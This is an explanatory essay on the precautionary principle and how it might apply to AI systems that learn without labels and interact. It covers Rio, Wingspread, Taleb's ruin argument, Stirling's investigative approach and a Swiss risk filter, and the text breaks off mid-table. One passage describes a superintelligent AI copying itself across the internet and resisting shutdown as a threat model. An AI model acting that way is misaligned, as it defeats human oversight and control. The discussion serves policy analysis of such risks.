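# The precautionary principle and complex AI systems that learn without labels and interact

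## What the precautionary principle says and why learning systems are hard to predict

The precautionary principle is a legal and policy rule that lets a government guard against serious harm before scientists have established that it will occur. West German officials developed the principle in the 1970s to deal with pollution. Governments have since applied it to food safety, medicine and trade, and some people who worry about artificial intelligence now want to apply it there too.

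The precautionary principle is harder to apply to AI than to pollution, where an inspector usually has a specific substance to suspect. When an AI system has found its own patterns in data and then exchanges outputs with other systems, nobody may be able to name the hazard in advance, and an engineer, a doctor and an economist may each understand only part of what the combined systems do. What the principle requires then depends on which version of it is meant and on what people do not know.

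### From West German clean air to Wingspread

The idea behind the precautionary principle is older than its name. In October 1971 the West German government sent parliament an environment programme (Bundesregierung, 1971). In it, the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote that environmental protection must not only react to damage but also use foresight (*Vorsorge*) and planning to prevent it. The law that became the basis for German rules on air quality, noise and plant safety dates from March 1974, according to *Federal Immissions Control Act Event* by the Umweltbundesamt, the German Environment Agency.

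In 1976 the German government declared precaution a guiding principle of its environmental policy. According to Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle*, the duty to prevent danger applies to damage that one can foresee with reasonable probability, while precaution means acting earlier, when officials have plausible or serious indications of harm but no proof. The government later stated, in the papers of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, that policy could not stop at harms whose effects and causes people already knew.

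*Vorsorge* was never a precise term. Jordan and O'Riordan, in *The Precautionary Principle in Contemporary Environmental Policy and Politics*, mention a German commentator who found at least eleven meanings for it. In the early 1980s the German government used it to justify strict action on acid rain and North Sea pollution, chiefly by requiring plants to install the best available equipment for cutting emissions. The motives were also economic. Germany pressed its European partners to adopt similar standards so that its industry would not lose out, and the principle was popular at home partly because it promised growth through clean technology. Jordan and O'Riordan expected the principle to be less popular wherever precaution meant withholding a new product.

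Ministers from eight countries endorsed both a mild and a very demanding version of precaution in London in November 1987. Their declaration appears in *Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea* (1987), from OSPAR, the commission that oversees the treaty on the North-East Atlantic. In it, the ministers accepted that states may have to restrict the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". They aimed to halve the inputs of persistent, toxic substances between 1985 and 1995. Their rule on dumping was much stricter. From 1989, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and they could show that the material posed no risk.

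Another passage covers cases with "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", and critics have read wording of this kind as permission to act without any evidence. David Gee rejects that reading in *More or less precaution?*, a 2013 chapter published by the European Environment Agency. Evidence can make a causal link plausible long before it proves the link, and precaution is appropriate in the meantime.

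The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, for which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The Maastricht Treaty put the principle into European law the same year but did not define it, according to Bourguignon's briefing for the European Parliament, *The precautionary principle* (2015).

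Some environmentalists wanted a stronger principle. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists to the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), participants complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. Their statement calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", and calls for an open, democratic process that considers every alternative, including no action.

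### Weak, strong and strongest forms

The precautionary principle has no single authoritative text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cites a count of at least 19 definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, puts the number above twenty and picks out three that differ in strictness: the Rio wording, the Wingspread wording and Blackwelder's 2002 formulation.

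| Form | What triggers action | Whether cost counts | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (Rio, 1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, without full scientific certainty | Yes: measures must be cost-effective, and states act according to their capabilities | Not stated |
| Strong (Wingspread, 1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment, even with some causal links unproved | Not mentioned | The proponent bears the burden, but the text sets no standard of proof |
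| Strongest (Blackwelder, 2002) | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is scientifically uncertain | Not mentioned | Nobody may proceed until science shows that the damage will not occur |

The weak form covers only serious or irreversible damage. The strong form drops that limit, so read literally, it applies even to threats of minor harm. It also says that measures "should" be taken without defining the word. Kaivanto points out that "should" could mean a moral duty that binds regardless of cost, or a goal to be weighed against other goals. Kaivanto infers from the setting that the Wingspread group meant a duty.

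The strongest form of the principle demands certainty, which no test can provide. Kaivanto compares it with American criminal law, where proof beyond reasonable doubt corresponds to a probability above 99% but below 100%. Blackwelder's wording, read literally, requires 100%. Critics of precaution often object that science never reaches certainty, so the principle would forbid everything. Bourguignon notes that these critics mainly have the strictest reading in mind, and against that reading their objection seems fair to me. It has little force against the weak form, which only removes one excuse for waiting. A no-risk rule may be tolerable for an act as narrow as dumping waste at sea, but for a general-purpose technology it amounts to a ban.

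[Correction to the paragraph above: I garbled the sentence beginning "Bourguignon notes". It should read: "Bourguignon notes that such critics mainly have the strictest reading in mind, and against that reading the objection is fair."]

The amount of evidence needed for action also varies. Sweden's chemicals law of 1973 let regulators act on a "scientific suspicion of risk", which the European Environment Agency places at a probability of 10 to 33%. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965 that the threshold should depend on the consequences of a mistake. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

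Neither the weak nor the strong form of the principle specifies a particular measure. According to the Umweltbundesamt, officials can gather information, restrict an activity or prohibit it. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, the response should be proportionate and open to review.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Lack of full scientific certainty" covers three different states of knowledge. Standard risk assessment multiplies the likelihood of an outcome by its severity, as TU Delft's *Managing Uncertainty and Ignorance* explains. With several possible outcomes, the products add up:

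expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Here each h is the size of a harm and each p is its probability.

Under **risk**, people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A motor insurer cannot tell which driver will crash, but it can use records of past drivers to reliably estimate the crash rate for the group.

Under **uncertainty**, people can list the possible harms but have no reliable probabilities for them. Someone who lends a spare key to a new neighbour can imagine a theft or a lost key, but has no record to estimate the odds from.

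Under **ignorance**, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. A family that bought an aerosol can in the 1960s could not have worried about the ozone layer, because nobody yet knew that the CFC gases in such cans could damage it.

One substance can belong to two of these states at once. The European Environment Agency treats asbestos as a known risk from 1930, but mesothelioma, a cancer it causes, came as a surprise in 1959. Antibiotics in animal feed were a case of uncertainty from 1965, when scientists suspected that they caused antibiotic resistance in humans. The EU banned their use as growth promoters in 1999.

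People can respond to a known risk by reducing exposure to a measured level, but under ignorance they have to rely on long-term monitoring, on warning signs such as persistence and wide spread, and on a diverse enough range of technologies to cope with surprises. Research helps, though it also uncovers new things that nobody understands. The Collingridge dilemma, as TU Delft describes it, makes this harder because early on people can still change a technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, society depends on it.

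### Learning with and without labels

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts numbers inside a program, called parameters, until the program does well on data. Engineers do not write out all the rules the program follows.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays, each marked "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" by a radiologist. In supervised learning, the program guesses the label for an image, and the training procedure adjusts the program's parameters to reduce the difference between its guess and the radiologist's answer. The hospital can hold back 1,000 images from training and test the program on them. If it gets 50 wrong, its error rate is about 5%. This is a risk in the strict sense, as long as future patients resemble those in the data.

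Unsupervised learning has no such answer sheet. Suppose a hospital asks a program to sort four patients into two groups by similarity. Ann is 30 with a temperature of 37 °C, Ben is 32 with 40 °C, Carla is 70 with 37 °C and Dev is 72 with 40 °C. On the raw numbers, a difference of 40 years outweighs a difference of 3 degrees, so the program puts Ann with Ben and Carla with Dev. If the hospital first rescales both measurements to run from 0 to 1, the program instead puts Ben with Dev, who both have fevers, and Ann with Carla.

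Neither result is wrong, because nobody gave the program a right answer. A nurse can see what the groups mean when there are four patients, but with 100,000 patients and 500 measurements, the program might group people by an undiagnosed illness, by the laboratory that tested their blood, or by something the staff have no name for.

Foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained mostly without human labels. In what researchers often call self-supervised learning, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its prediction is checked against the actual text. As its predictions improve, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else that nobody specified. Developers then tune the model to favour answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a correct proof or working code. Tuning shapes the behaviour that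 developers think to rate or check, but it does not show them everything the model learned earlier.

### Why small causes can have large effects

Even a model that people understood well could behave unexpectedly in a larger system. Everyday planning assumes that a small change has a small effect, and that people can test parts separately and add up the results. These assumptions hold in a linear system, where the output changes in proportion to the input.

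Many systems are nonlinear. One example is an emergency department that can treat ten patients an hour. In the simplest textbook queue model, with random arrivals and treatment times, patients spend an average of 1/(10 − *a*) hours there when *a* patients arrive each hour. Going from five arrivals to six lengthens the average stay from 12 minutes to 15. Going from eight to nine lengthens it from 30 minutes to 60, and at ten the queue grows without limit. A triage program that sends in one extra patient an hour would look harmless in a trial on a quiet day, but could double the average stay on a busy one.

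Feedback occurs when a system's output is fed back into it as input. For example, a hospital model marks one group of patients as high-risk, doctors test that group more, the tests find more illness, and the next version of the model, trained on those records, rates that group's risk even higher. If each round passes on a fraction g of the previous round's disturbance, the total effect is 1 + g + g² + … times the original disturbance. This sum equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below one and grows without limit when g is one or more. The total is twice the original disturbance when g is one half and ten times the original when g is nine tenths.

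Tight coupling means that parts depend on one another with little delay or slack. A clerk who carries triage scores to the bed office on paper may notice one that makes no sense, but she has no chance to if software passes the score on in a millisecond.

Together these features can produce emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of the whole system that nobody designed into the parts and that is hard to predict from them. Suppose two online shops sell the same $10 book. One shop's program always charges 99% of its rival's price, and the other's always charges 130%. Each full round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.30, or about 1.29, so after twenty rounds the book costs more than $1,500. Neither program is written to keep raising prices, and each behaves sensibly if its rival's price stays fixed. If the second shop charged 101% instead, the price would drift slowly down. Tests of either program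 alone would not reveal that such a modest change determines whether the price soars.

The European Environment Agency reports that a stimulating home seems to reduce the harm that lead does to children, while lead can reduce the benefit of such a home, so studying either factor alone is misleading. It concludes that "very small changes in key variables can have profound effects" in complex systems. This evidence concerns bodies and ecosystems, and software differs from both because engineers can copy it, rerun it and log what it does. Many connected systems are also stable, because weak feedback dies out and spare capacity absorbs faults. But testing the parts does not show whether the system they form will be stable.

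### Four positions and the questions between them

Some people reserve precaution for the risk of ruin, a loss from which the affected system cannot recover. Others, in line with the Health Council of the Netherlands' *Prudent precaution* (2008), treat precaution as a careful way of investigating and handling unknown risks, which may or may not end in a ban. Supporters of permission by default, who often invoke an "innovation principle", would allow AI systems unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. Kaivanto argues that regulators should weigh the risk of blocking a beneficial system (a Type I error) against the risk of allowing a harmful one (a Type II error).

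These positions differ on whether anyone can predict, before release, how such a system will behave; whether people can stop it and undo the damage if it does harm; what people lose while they wait; and whether the developer must prove that the system is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous.

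## The view that precaution applies only to the risk of ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make the main case for applying precaution only to the risk of ruin, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who studies extreme events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher. Their co-authors, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, work on mathematics and complex systems.

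This rule covers far fewer cases than the Wingspread statement but is stricter where it applies. It concerns only actions that might severely harm the public as a whole, for example by damaging global health or the environment. Nobody may take such an action without "scientific near-certainty" that it is safe. Its proponents must supply the proof, and no benefit justifies an exception. For other dangers, Taleb and colleagues want people to weigh risks and benefits as usual. They accept that there was a case for caution about cigarettes long before the proof was complete, but they think people could balance that caution against other considerations.

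### Harm that spreads and has no way back

Taleb and colleagues distinguish harm that stays local from harm that spreads. When a bridge collapses, people die and the builder may go bankrupt, but other bridges stay up and engineers can study the wreck. When a new infectious disease escapes, each case can cause more cases. Past data and cost-benefit analysis work well enough for local harm because the damage from a miscalculation is limited, but harm that spreads has no such limit.

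The worst spreading harm ends in ruin. Mathematicians describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that a system can enter but never leave. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and win it back, but not if he loses everything. Taleb and colleagues are concerned with the ruin of a whole society or of life on Earth, not with individuals, who may risk their own money. They argue that losing everything is far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, because the survivors of a partial loss can rebuild.

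Interdependence makes extreme losses more likely. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its computer system on any given day. If the systems are separate and fail independently, an average of one hospital a day loses its system, and the chance that all 100 fail together is 0.01 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. If all the hospitals share one system with the same 1% chance of failure, the average is still one hospital a day, but all 100 fail together on about one day in 100.

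Statisticians call the separate hospitals a thin-tailed case, because no single day can dominate the total. The shared system is closer to a fat-tailed case, in which one event can outweigh all the others. Taleb and colleagues point out that wealth is fat-tailed, unlike body weight, because one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. They also cite the 2008 financial crash. Banks had come to depend on one another so heavily that a local shock could spread worldwide, yet the figures since the 1980s had looked so stable that economists spoke of a "great moderation".

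Taleb sometimes overstates how isolated people used to be. In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson* (Ferriss, 2023), he said that plague once took over 300 years to get from Constantinople to northern England, and that a disease could now cover the planet in a weekend. The Black Death made that journey in about two years. He is right that air travel has made the spread much faster, but medieval people already had enough contact for plague to devastate a continent.

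### Why evidence of ruin comes too late

Counting accidents, the usual way to learn how dangerous something is, cannot work for ruin, because there is no recovery from the first accident. A record without accidents is also only limited evidence of safety. An activity with a 3-in-1,000 risk of ruin each time would still have a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds unharmed. Taleb and colleagues compare people who rely on such a record to a player who thinks Russian roulette is safe because the gun did not go off last time.

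They think science can still help here. Investigators can study how a system is connected to find out whether a failure in one place could reach all the others, even without knowing what the failure would be. This is the part of their argument that is most useful for AI.

Proponents of this view also reject uncertainty as a reason for less caution. They argue that someone who distrusts climate models should be more cautious about the climate, because greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions and only the bad ones are irreversible.

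### Nuclear power and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues try out their test on two technologies that many people fear, and reach opposite verdicts. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but scientists have studied radiation, meltdowns and waste at length, and the damage from a single plant is much smaller than global. Governments can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of nuclear power, at least in small quantities. In large quantities, Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to it. (Taleb disclosed that an American nuclear industry body had paid him to lecture on risk in 2011.)

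Genetically modified crops fail the test even in small amounts, because they can reproduce and cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the altered genes from the rest. The crops also reach almost everyone's food. By 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified. Traditional breeders change plants too, but slowly and in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out where it arose. A company that engineers one variety and sells it across a continent skips this slow, local selection. Vaccines pass the test because Taleb and colleagues see no systemic risk in them, and antibiotics pass as long as their use stays local.

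Taleb and colleagues give reasons to think that altered genes from crops will spread and persist, and they mention possible toxic effects on people who eat the crops, but they never explain how either could lead to ruin. They reply that nobody should expose a whole system to something merely because current models predict no harm. But if the test doesn't require a plausible path to ruin, it would apply to any technology that spreads widely and can't be recalled. The internet is one such technology, yet Taleb and colleagues praise it as an example of engineering by small, well-tested changes.

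### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A small risk of ruin adds up when people take it again and again. If the chance of ruin is p each time, the chance of surviving once is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

chance of ruin after n exposures = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 9.5% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 99.995% after 100,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people who keep taking such risks will eventually be ruined "with probability 1", and that society should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

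The formula is correct, but it assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If the risk changes, the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and as long as no single exposure is certain to be fatal, ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + … grows without limit. Suppose each risk is half the one before, starting from 1/10,000. Then the sum is

1/10,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2/10,000

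and the total chance of ruin stays below 2 in 10,000 however long people go on.

Even if ruin is certain in the long run, that may mean little in practice. If the risk falls more slowly, from 1/10,000 to 1/20,000 to 1/30,000 and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain. But the number of exposures needed for the chance of ruin to reach 50% has more than 3,000 digits.

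The risk from each release could also rise. If each new AI model were twice as dangerous as the one before, starting from 1/10,000, ten releases would carry a total risk of about 10%, slightly more than the total for 1,000 releases at the constant rate. A regulator would therefore need to know whether developers make their models safer faster than they make them more powerful, which the formula doesn't show.

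It also does not justify a ban on every exposure. If people take a 1 in 10,000 risk only once, the risk remains 1 in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues answer that whatever reasoning allows the first exposure will also allow the next. That is a reasonable warning about how governments behave, but a government could also set a limit on the total risk and count each exposure against it.

### The problem with infinite cost

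Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by how much people lose and for how long. If the loss lasts forever, they say, the harm is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

The main objection is that if ruin counts as infinitely bad, so does any chance of it, whether 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion. The calculation then gives no reason to worry more about the likelier risk. Anyone could then block any project by telling a story, however far-fetched, in which it leads to human extinction.

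Acting and not acting can both risk ruin. Suppose natural disasters give humanity a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin every year. A new technology would halve that chance, but switching it on carries a one-off 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin. Over 10,000 years, the chance of ruin is about 63% without the technology and about 39% with it. If ruin counts as an infinite loss, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses cannot show which is better. A flat ban on actions that risk ruin would forbid the technology, even though using it is the safer choice.

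Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule covers only harm that spreads and cannot be undone. A person who crosses the road risks one life, and the mistake does not spread to other people. The Loch Ness monster, if it existed, could hurt only people at Loch Ness. They say scratching one's nose has practically zero risk of setting off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because the planet has survived trillions of small variations a day for three billion years.

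These replies answer the examples of the road, the monster and the nose. However, they limit only the kind of harm that counts and set no minimum probability. An absurd story about global extinction still describes spreading, irreversible harm. To exclude it, people have to judge which risks are real, and Taleb and colleagues do little to explain what makes a risk "genuine". Read later limited the principle to "sane possibilities of ruin", according to *The Precautionary Principle reworked* (2016), the Future of Humanity Institute's notice for one of his talks. That is sensible, but it means people must again judge probability, which treating ruin as an infinite harm had seemed to make unnecessary.

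Taleb and colleagues have a weaker answer to the problem of risks on both sides. They call the threat of famine without modified crops a red herring, because they blame hunger on bad policy and think there are simpler remedies. More generally, they warn that adding something new to ward off a threat usually creates other dangers, and they prefer to remove the cause or put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. This is good advice when a safe alternative exists. The notice for Read's talk includes an exception for "genuine triage", which seems to be a concession that sometimes no safe alternative exists.

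People can justify precaution against ruin without treating ruin as infinitely bad. Price (2023), a philosopher responding to the debate about AI risk, proposes that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Suppose people would ignore a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill ten. By the same standard of expected deaths, they could ignore an event that would kill all eight billion people only if its probability were below about 1 in 800 billion. This standard is still extremely strict, but it lets people compare two dangers and choose the smaller.

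### Which AI systems would meet the test

Taleb and colleagues do not mention AI in their 2014 paper, so anyone who applies their rule to AI has to extrapolate. A triage model that runs on one hospital's computers is clearly outside the rule, because the harm stays local. It may still kill patients, so the hospital should test it carefully.

The case is less clear if thousands of hospitals buy the same model, because they would all share its faults. In a chart, Taleb and colleagues assign precaution to any danger that is both fat-tailed and systemic, which might include this one. But it would not count as ruin by their definition, because the hospitals could switch the model off and go back to paper. The crash of 2008 is ambiguous in the same way, since it was systemic and extreme but the world economy recovered. The definition of ruin is a better guide than the chart, because the argument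 for ignoring benefits depends on recovery being impossible.

Publishing a model's parameters, so that anyone can download and run it, resembles releasing a genetically modified plant, because the developer cannot recall the copies. However, an irreversible release does not always cause irreparable harm. A model that only writes poetry will still be harmless when a million people have it. A model that could help someone make a contagious virus could cause irreparable harm, since the virus would spread even if the model did not.

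The clearest candidate for causing ruin is a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and resist attempts to shut it down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes how a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, might spread copies of itself across the internet like a computer virus, leaving no central switch to turn off. Whether people could stop such a system is an empirical question, as is how far errors travel between today's connected systems.

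Training a model without labels makes it harder to rule out dangerous abilities, but on this view precaution applies only if those abilities could cause ruin. How the developer releases the model also matters. A developer that starts with a few users and can withdraw the model can learn from local failures, which is how Taleb and colleagues think progress should work. It loses this protection if it gives everyone the same model at once.

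Read has since written about AI in *What is to be done?*, the abstract of a lecture. He doubts that anyone will build a genuine superintelligence and says that present systems do not deserve to be called intelligent. He nevertheless thinks that "Stupid AI" could destroy humanity or greatly diminish it, because it makes accidental nuclear war, financial collapse, dangerous synthetic biology and disinformation more likely. He calls it insanity to leave AI largely unregulated. On this account, AI can contribute to ruin by making other disasters more likely, even if it would not cause ruin directly, so many more systems would come under suspicion. Read does not give probabilities or apply the 2014 test.

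Taleb's recent remarks on AI are about money. According to the Ukrainian news report *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), he warned in October 2026 that naive investors were buying shares in AI companies even though the pioneers of a new technology rarely end up with the profits. This warning concerns the ruin of investors and doesn't show whether he thinks AI could ruin humanity.

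Others already demand something much like the 2014 rule. In late 2025 a coalition that included AI researchers and Nobel laureates called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public firmly supports building it. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urges the British government to lead such a pause. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also warned of grave risks in September 2026 and called for slower development, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Their warnings make it hard to dismiss the danger as an outsiders' fantasy, though they don't establish how large it is.

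### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the Rio wording and think the alarm among AI experts is enough to establish a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Like Taleb and colleagues, they argue that proof may come too late. They quote a warning, "The proof, we fear, will kill us," that a diplomat from Vanuatu gave about climate change in 1991.

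The Rio wording rules out one excuse for inaction but does not clearly require states to act. To argue that states must act, Druzin and colleagues rely on the duty of due diligence, which requires reasonable care to prevent harm. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this duty applies where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

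Druzin and colleagues also invoke the right to life, because human rights bodies can hear complaints against states. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2019 that governments must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody has yet died. The committee later considered a complaint about sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead, so the threat need not be imminent. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from what companies do. Druzin and colleagues infer that states must assess the risk from AI and put laws and supervision in place.

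They also cite authorities that weigh against their argument. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment, and the Human Rights Committee's endorsement of precaution appears in a passage about the environment and climate change. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to life. No court has yet applied these rules to extinction from AI, so the claim that this duty exists is as much an argument for what the law should be as a description of current law.

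Druzin and colleagues' argument does not depend on the harm being infinite. They point out that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and well-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Taleb and colleagues criticise Sunstein for failing to separate local harm from global ruin, but his position on such catastrophes is close to theirs.

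The due diligence cases support a duty to investigate and supervise AI more strongly than a duty to ban it. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open, but say developers should have to understand the dangers of their products before selling them. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty in dispute.

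## The view that precaution is a way of investigating unknown risks

Some supporters of precaution think investigation is most of what the principle requires. In their view, officials who do not know what a new technology might do should look for harm earlier and more widely than usual before choosing a measure, which could be as mild as a warning label.

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, sets out the theory in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (2016). He argues that the principle determines when people should take more care but leaves open how strict they should be. He lists possible measures, including stronger standards, licences, monitoring, liability rules and compensation schemes. Stirling applies precaution to any possible serious or irreversible harm where the science is unsettled, while Taleb and colleagues reserve it for ruin. Stirling's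 version therefore covers many more AI systems but requires less of each.

Stirling denies that this makes precaution hostile to technology. Inventors can usually pursue several paths, and an obstacle on one helps another. For example, doubts about nuclear power helped renewable energy, and doubts about genetically modified crops helped breeders who use genetic tests to select ordinary plants. This reply is less convincing when a delayed technology has no close substitute.

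### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Stirling sorts incomplete knowledge by asking whether people know how likely the outcomes are and whether they can agree on what the outcomes are.

| | Outcomes clear | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities known** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities unknown** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Stirling also considers ambiguity, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose a triage program shortens the average wait in an emergency department by ten minutes but makes patients over 80 wait twenty minutes longer. The staff can measure both effects exactly and still disagree about whether the program does harm. More data will not settle that disagreement, so Stirling wants the people affected to take part in the discussion.

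Ordinary risk assessment suits only the top left of the table. Elsewhere, a single precise figure can mislead. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many reported tiny margins of error or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude. Together, the studies could support almost any ranking of the technologies, but an official who read only one would have thought the question settled.

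Stirling wants expert advisers to report their disagreements and the assumptions behind them. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee already publishes its members' differing recommendations and reasons, and it still sets a rate. In 2003, Stirling sat on a British scientific review of genetically modified crops that described the gaps in the evidence and the experts' disagreements. He says supporters and critics of the crops worked together better because neither side had to win.

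His 2016 paper lists 17 features of a precautionary investigation, many of them drawn from past failures. Investigators should compare a technology with its alternatives, question its claimed benefits as well as its risks, and use knowledge from outside the specialist disciplines, such as what birdwatchers knew about fish stocks. They should also look for warning signs such as persistence. A Swiss team tried to find similar warning signs for computers.

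### The Swiss study of pervasive computing

In 2002 the Swiss Center for Technology Assessment commissioned one of the first precautionary studies of a mass consumer technology. *Assessing the Human, Social, and Environmental Risks of Pervasive Computing* (Hilty, Som and Köhler, 2004) describes the study's method. "Pervasive computing" meant putting small computers with sensors and wireless connections into everyday objects. This was still mostly a vision, so the team had no record of accidents.

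The team did not know how widely people would use the technology, so they wrote three ten-year scenarios. In the cautious scenario, companies push the technology but consumers adopt it slowly. In the high-tech scenario, consumers want everything that is technically and economically feasible. The average scenario is a compromise between the two. The team could therefore say that a certain risk will arise if the world comes to resemble a certain scenario. Such conditional findings are useful to governments because their decisions affect which scenario comes true.

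The team also did not know whether some of the suspected causes could do any harm at all. Hilty and colleagues call such a danger a "potential risk". The phrase sounds redundant, since a risk is already a possible harm, but they give each word a job. "Potential" means that the causal mechanism may not exist, and "risk" means that if it does exist, it does harm only some of the time. In symbols:

chance of harm to one person = q × p

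Here q is the chance that the mechanism exists, and p is the chance that it harms a given person if it does.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that weak radio waves can make people ill at all, and that if they can, 1 user in 1,000 will fall ill. Each user then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of illness. Among a million users, that makes an average of 100 cases, but the actual number will be either zero or about 1,000, because every user's risk depends on the same unknown fact.

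Hilty and colleagues had no basis for the numbers in this calculation, so they invited experts to two workshops instead. The first included academics from engineering, computer science, medicine, environmental science, social science and ethics. The second included consumer organisations, government agencies, companies and politically active scientists. The workshops produced a list of 23 potential risks, including allergic reactions to electronics worn on the skin and the loss of privacy. The team merged similar items to get 17.

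To rank them, the team built a risk filter, a set of qualitative criteria for comparing possible harms whose probabilities are unknown. They took the idea from environmental chemistry. A chemist can treat a new substance as more worrying if it persists and builds up in living things, even if nobody knows what it does there. The Swiss filter has four criteria:

- **Irreversibility:** Would it be practically impossible for society to go back?
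- **Delay:** Would the harm appear late, compared with how fast the technology spreads?
- **Conflict:** Are people exposed against their will (voluntariness), and do some people bear the risk while others get the benefit (fairness)?
- **Burden on posterity:** Would future generations find it harder to meet their needs?

Hilty and colleagues defend the first two criteria as simply rational. People usually learn more over time, so they should keep their options open. A long delay also lets a harmful technology spread before anyone notices the harm. The other criteria rest on ethical values, which the team states openly.

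The team rated voluntariness and fairness separately, so each potential risk received five ratings. They meant to keep only risks with at least two high ratings, though rising healthcare costs stayed in with one. Ten of the 17 risks remained, and the team grouped them into five clusters: radiation, stress on users, loss of free choice, damage to the environment, and the loss of traceable causes.

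### When nobody can trace the cause

The loss of traceable causes was the only one of the 17 to score at least medium on every criterion. The team rated it high for irreversibility, voluntariness and fairness, and medium for delay and burden on posterity.

The worry is that liability may be hard to assign. Whoever causes damage normally has to pay for it, but the behaviour of a networked system depends on interactions among programs, devices, data and users, and many different companies may have supplied the parts. Suppose a laboratory's software update changes the unit in which it reports a blood test. A hospital's dosing program does not check the unit, a nurse approves the dose because the program is usually right, and the patient is poisoned. The patient would have been fine if any one of these three things had not happened, so everyone involved can blame someone else.

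Testing every combination in advance is not feasible either. A system with 20 components, each of which comes in two versions, has 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million.

Hilty and colleagues concluded that it would be practically impossible to isolate the cause of such damage, "either mathematically or legally", and that a growing part of daily life would in effect escape liability. They expected few people to notice the problem until networked computers controlled much of everyday life, by which time it would be hard to undo. They also feared that people who got used to acting irresponsibly might harm later generations.

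"Practically impossible" is too strong, because engineers can make each component record what it received and sent, which would expose the changed unit in the hospital example. Lawmakers can also change who has to prove fault. But records help less when one component is a model that found its own patterns in data, because they may show that the model recommended a high dose but not why.

### The filter applied to an AI agent

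Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads a customer's email, buys things and negotiates with other companies' agents. One potential risk is that an agent makes an expensive mistake and nobody can work out whose system caused it. Hilty and colleagues want people to apply the same criteria to going without a technology, so the table also includes ratings for a ban. The ratings are invented for this example, and another group might well choose different ones.

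| Criterion | Untraceable mistakes, if almost everyone uses agents | Loss of help, if nobody may use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | High: shops and offices have closed their counters and phone lines | Low: the government can lift the ban |
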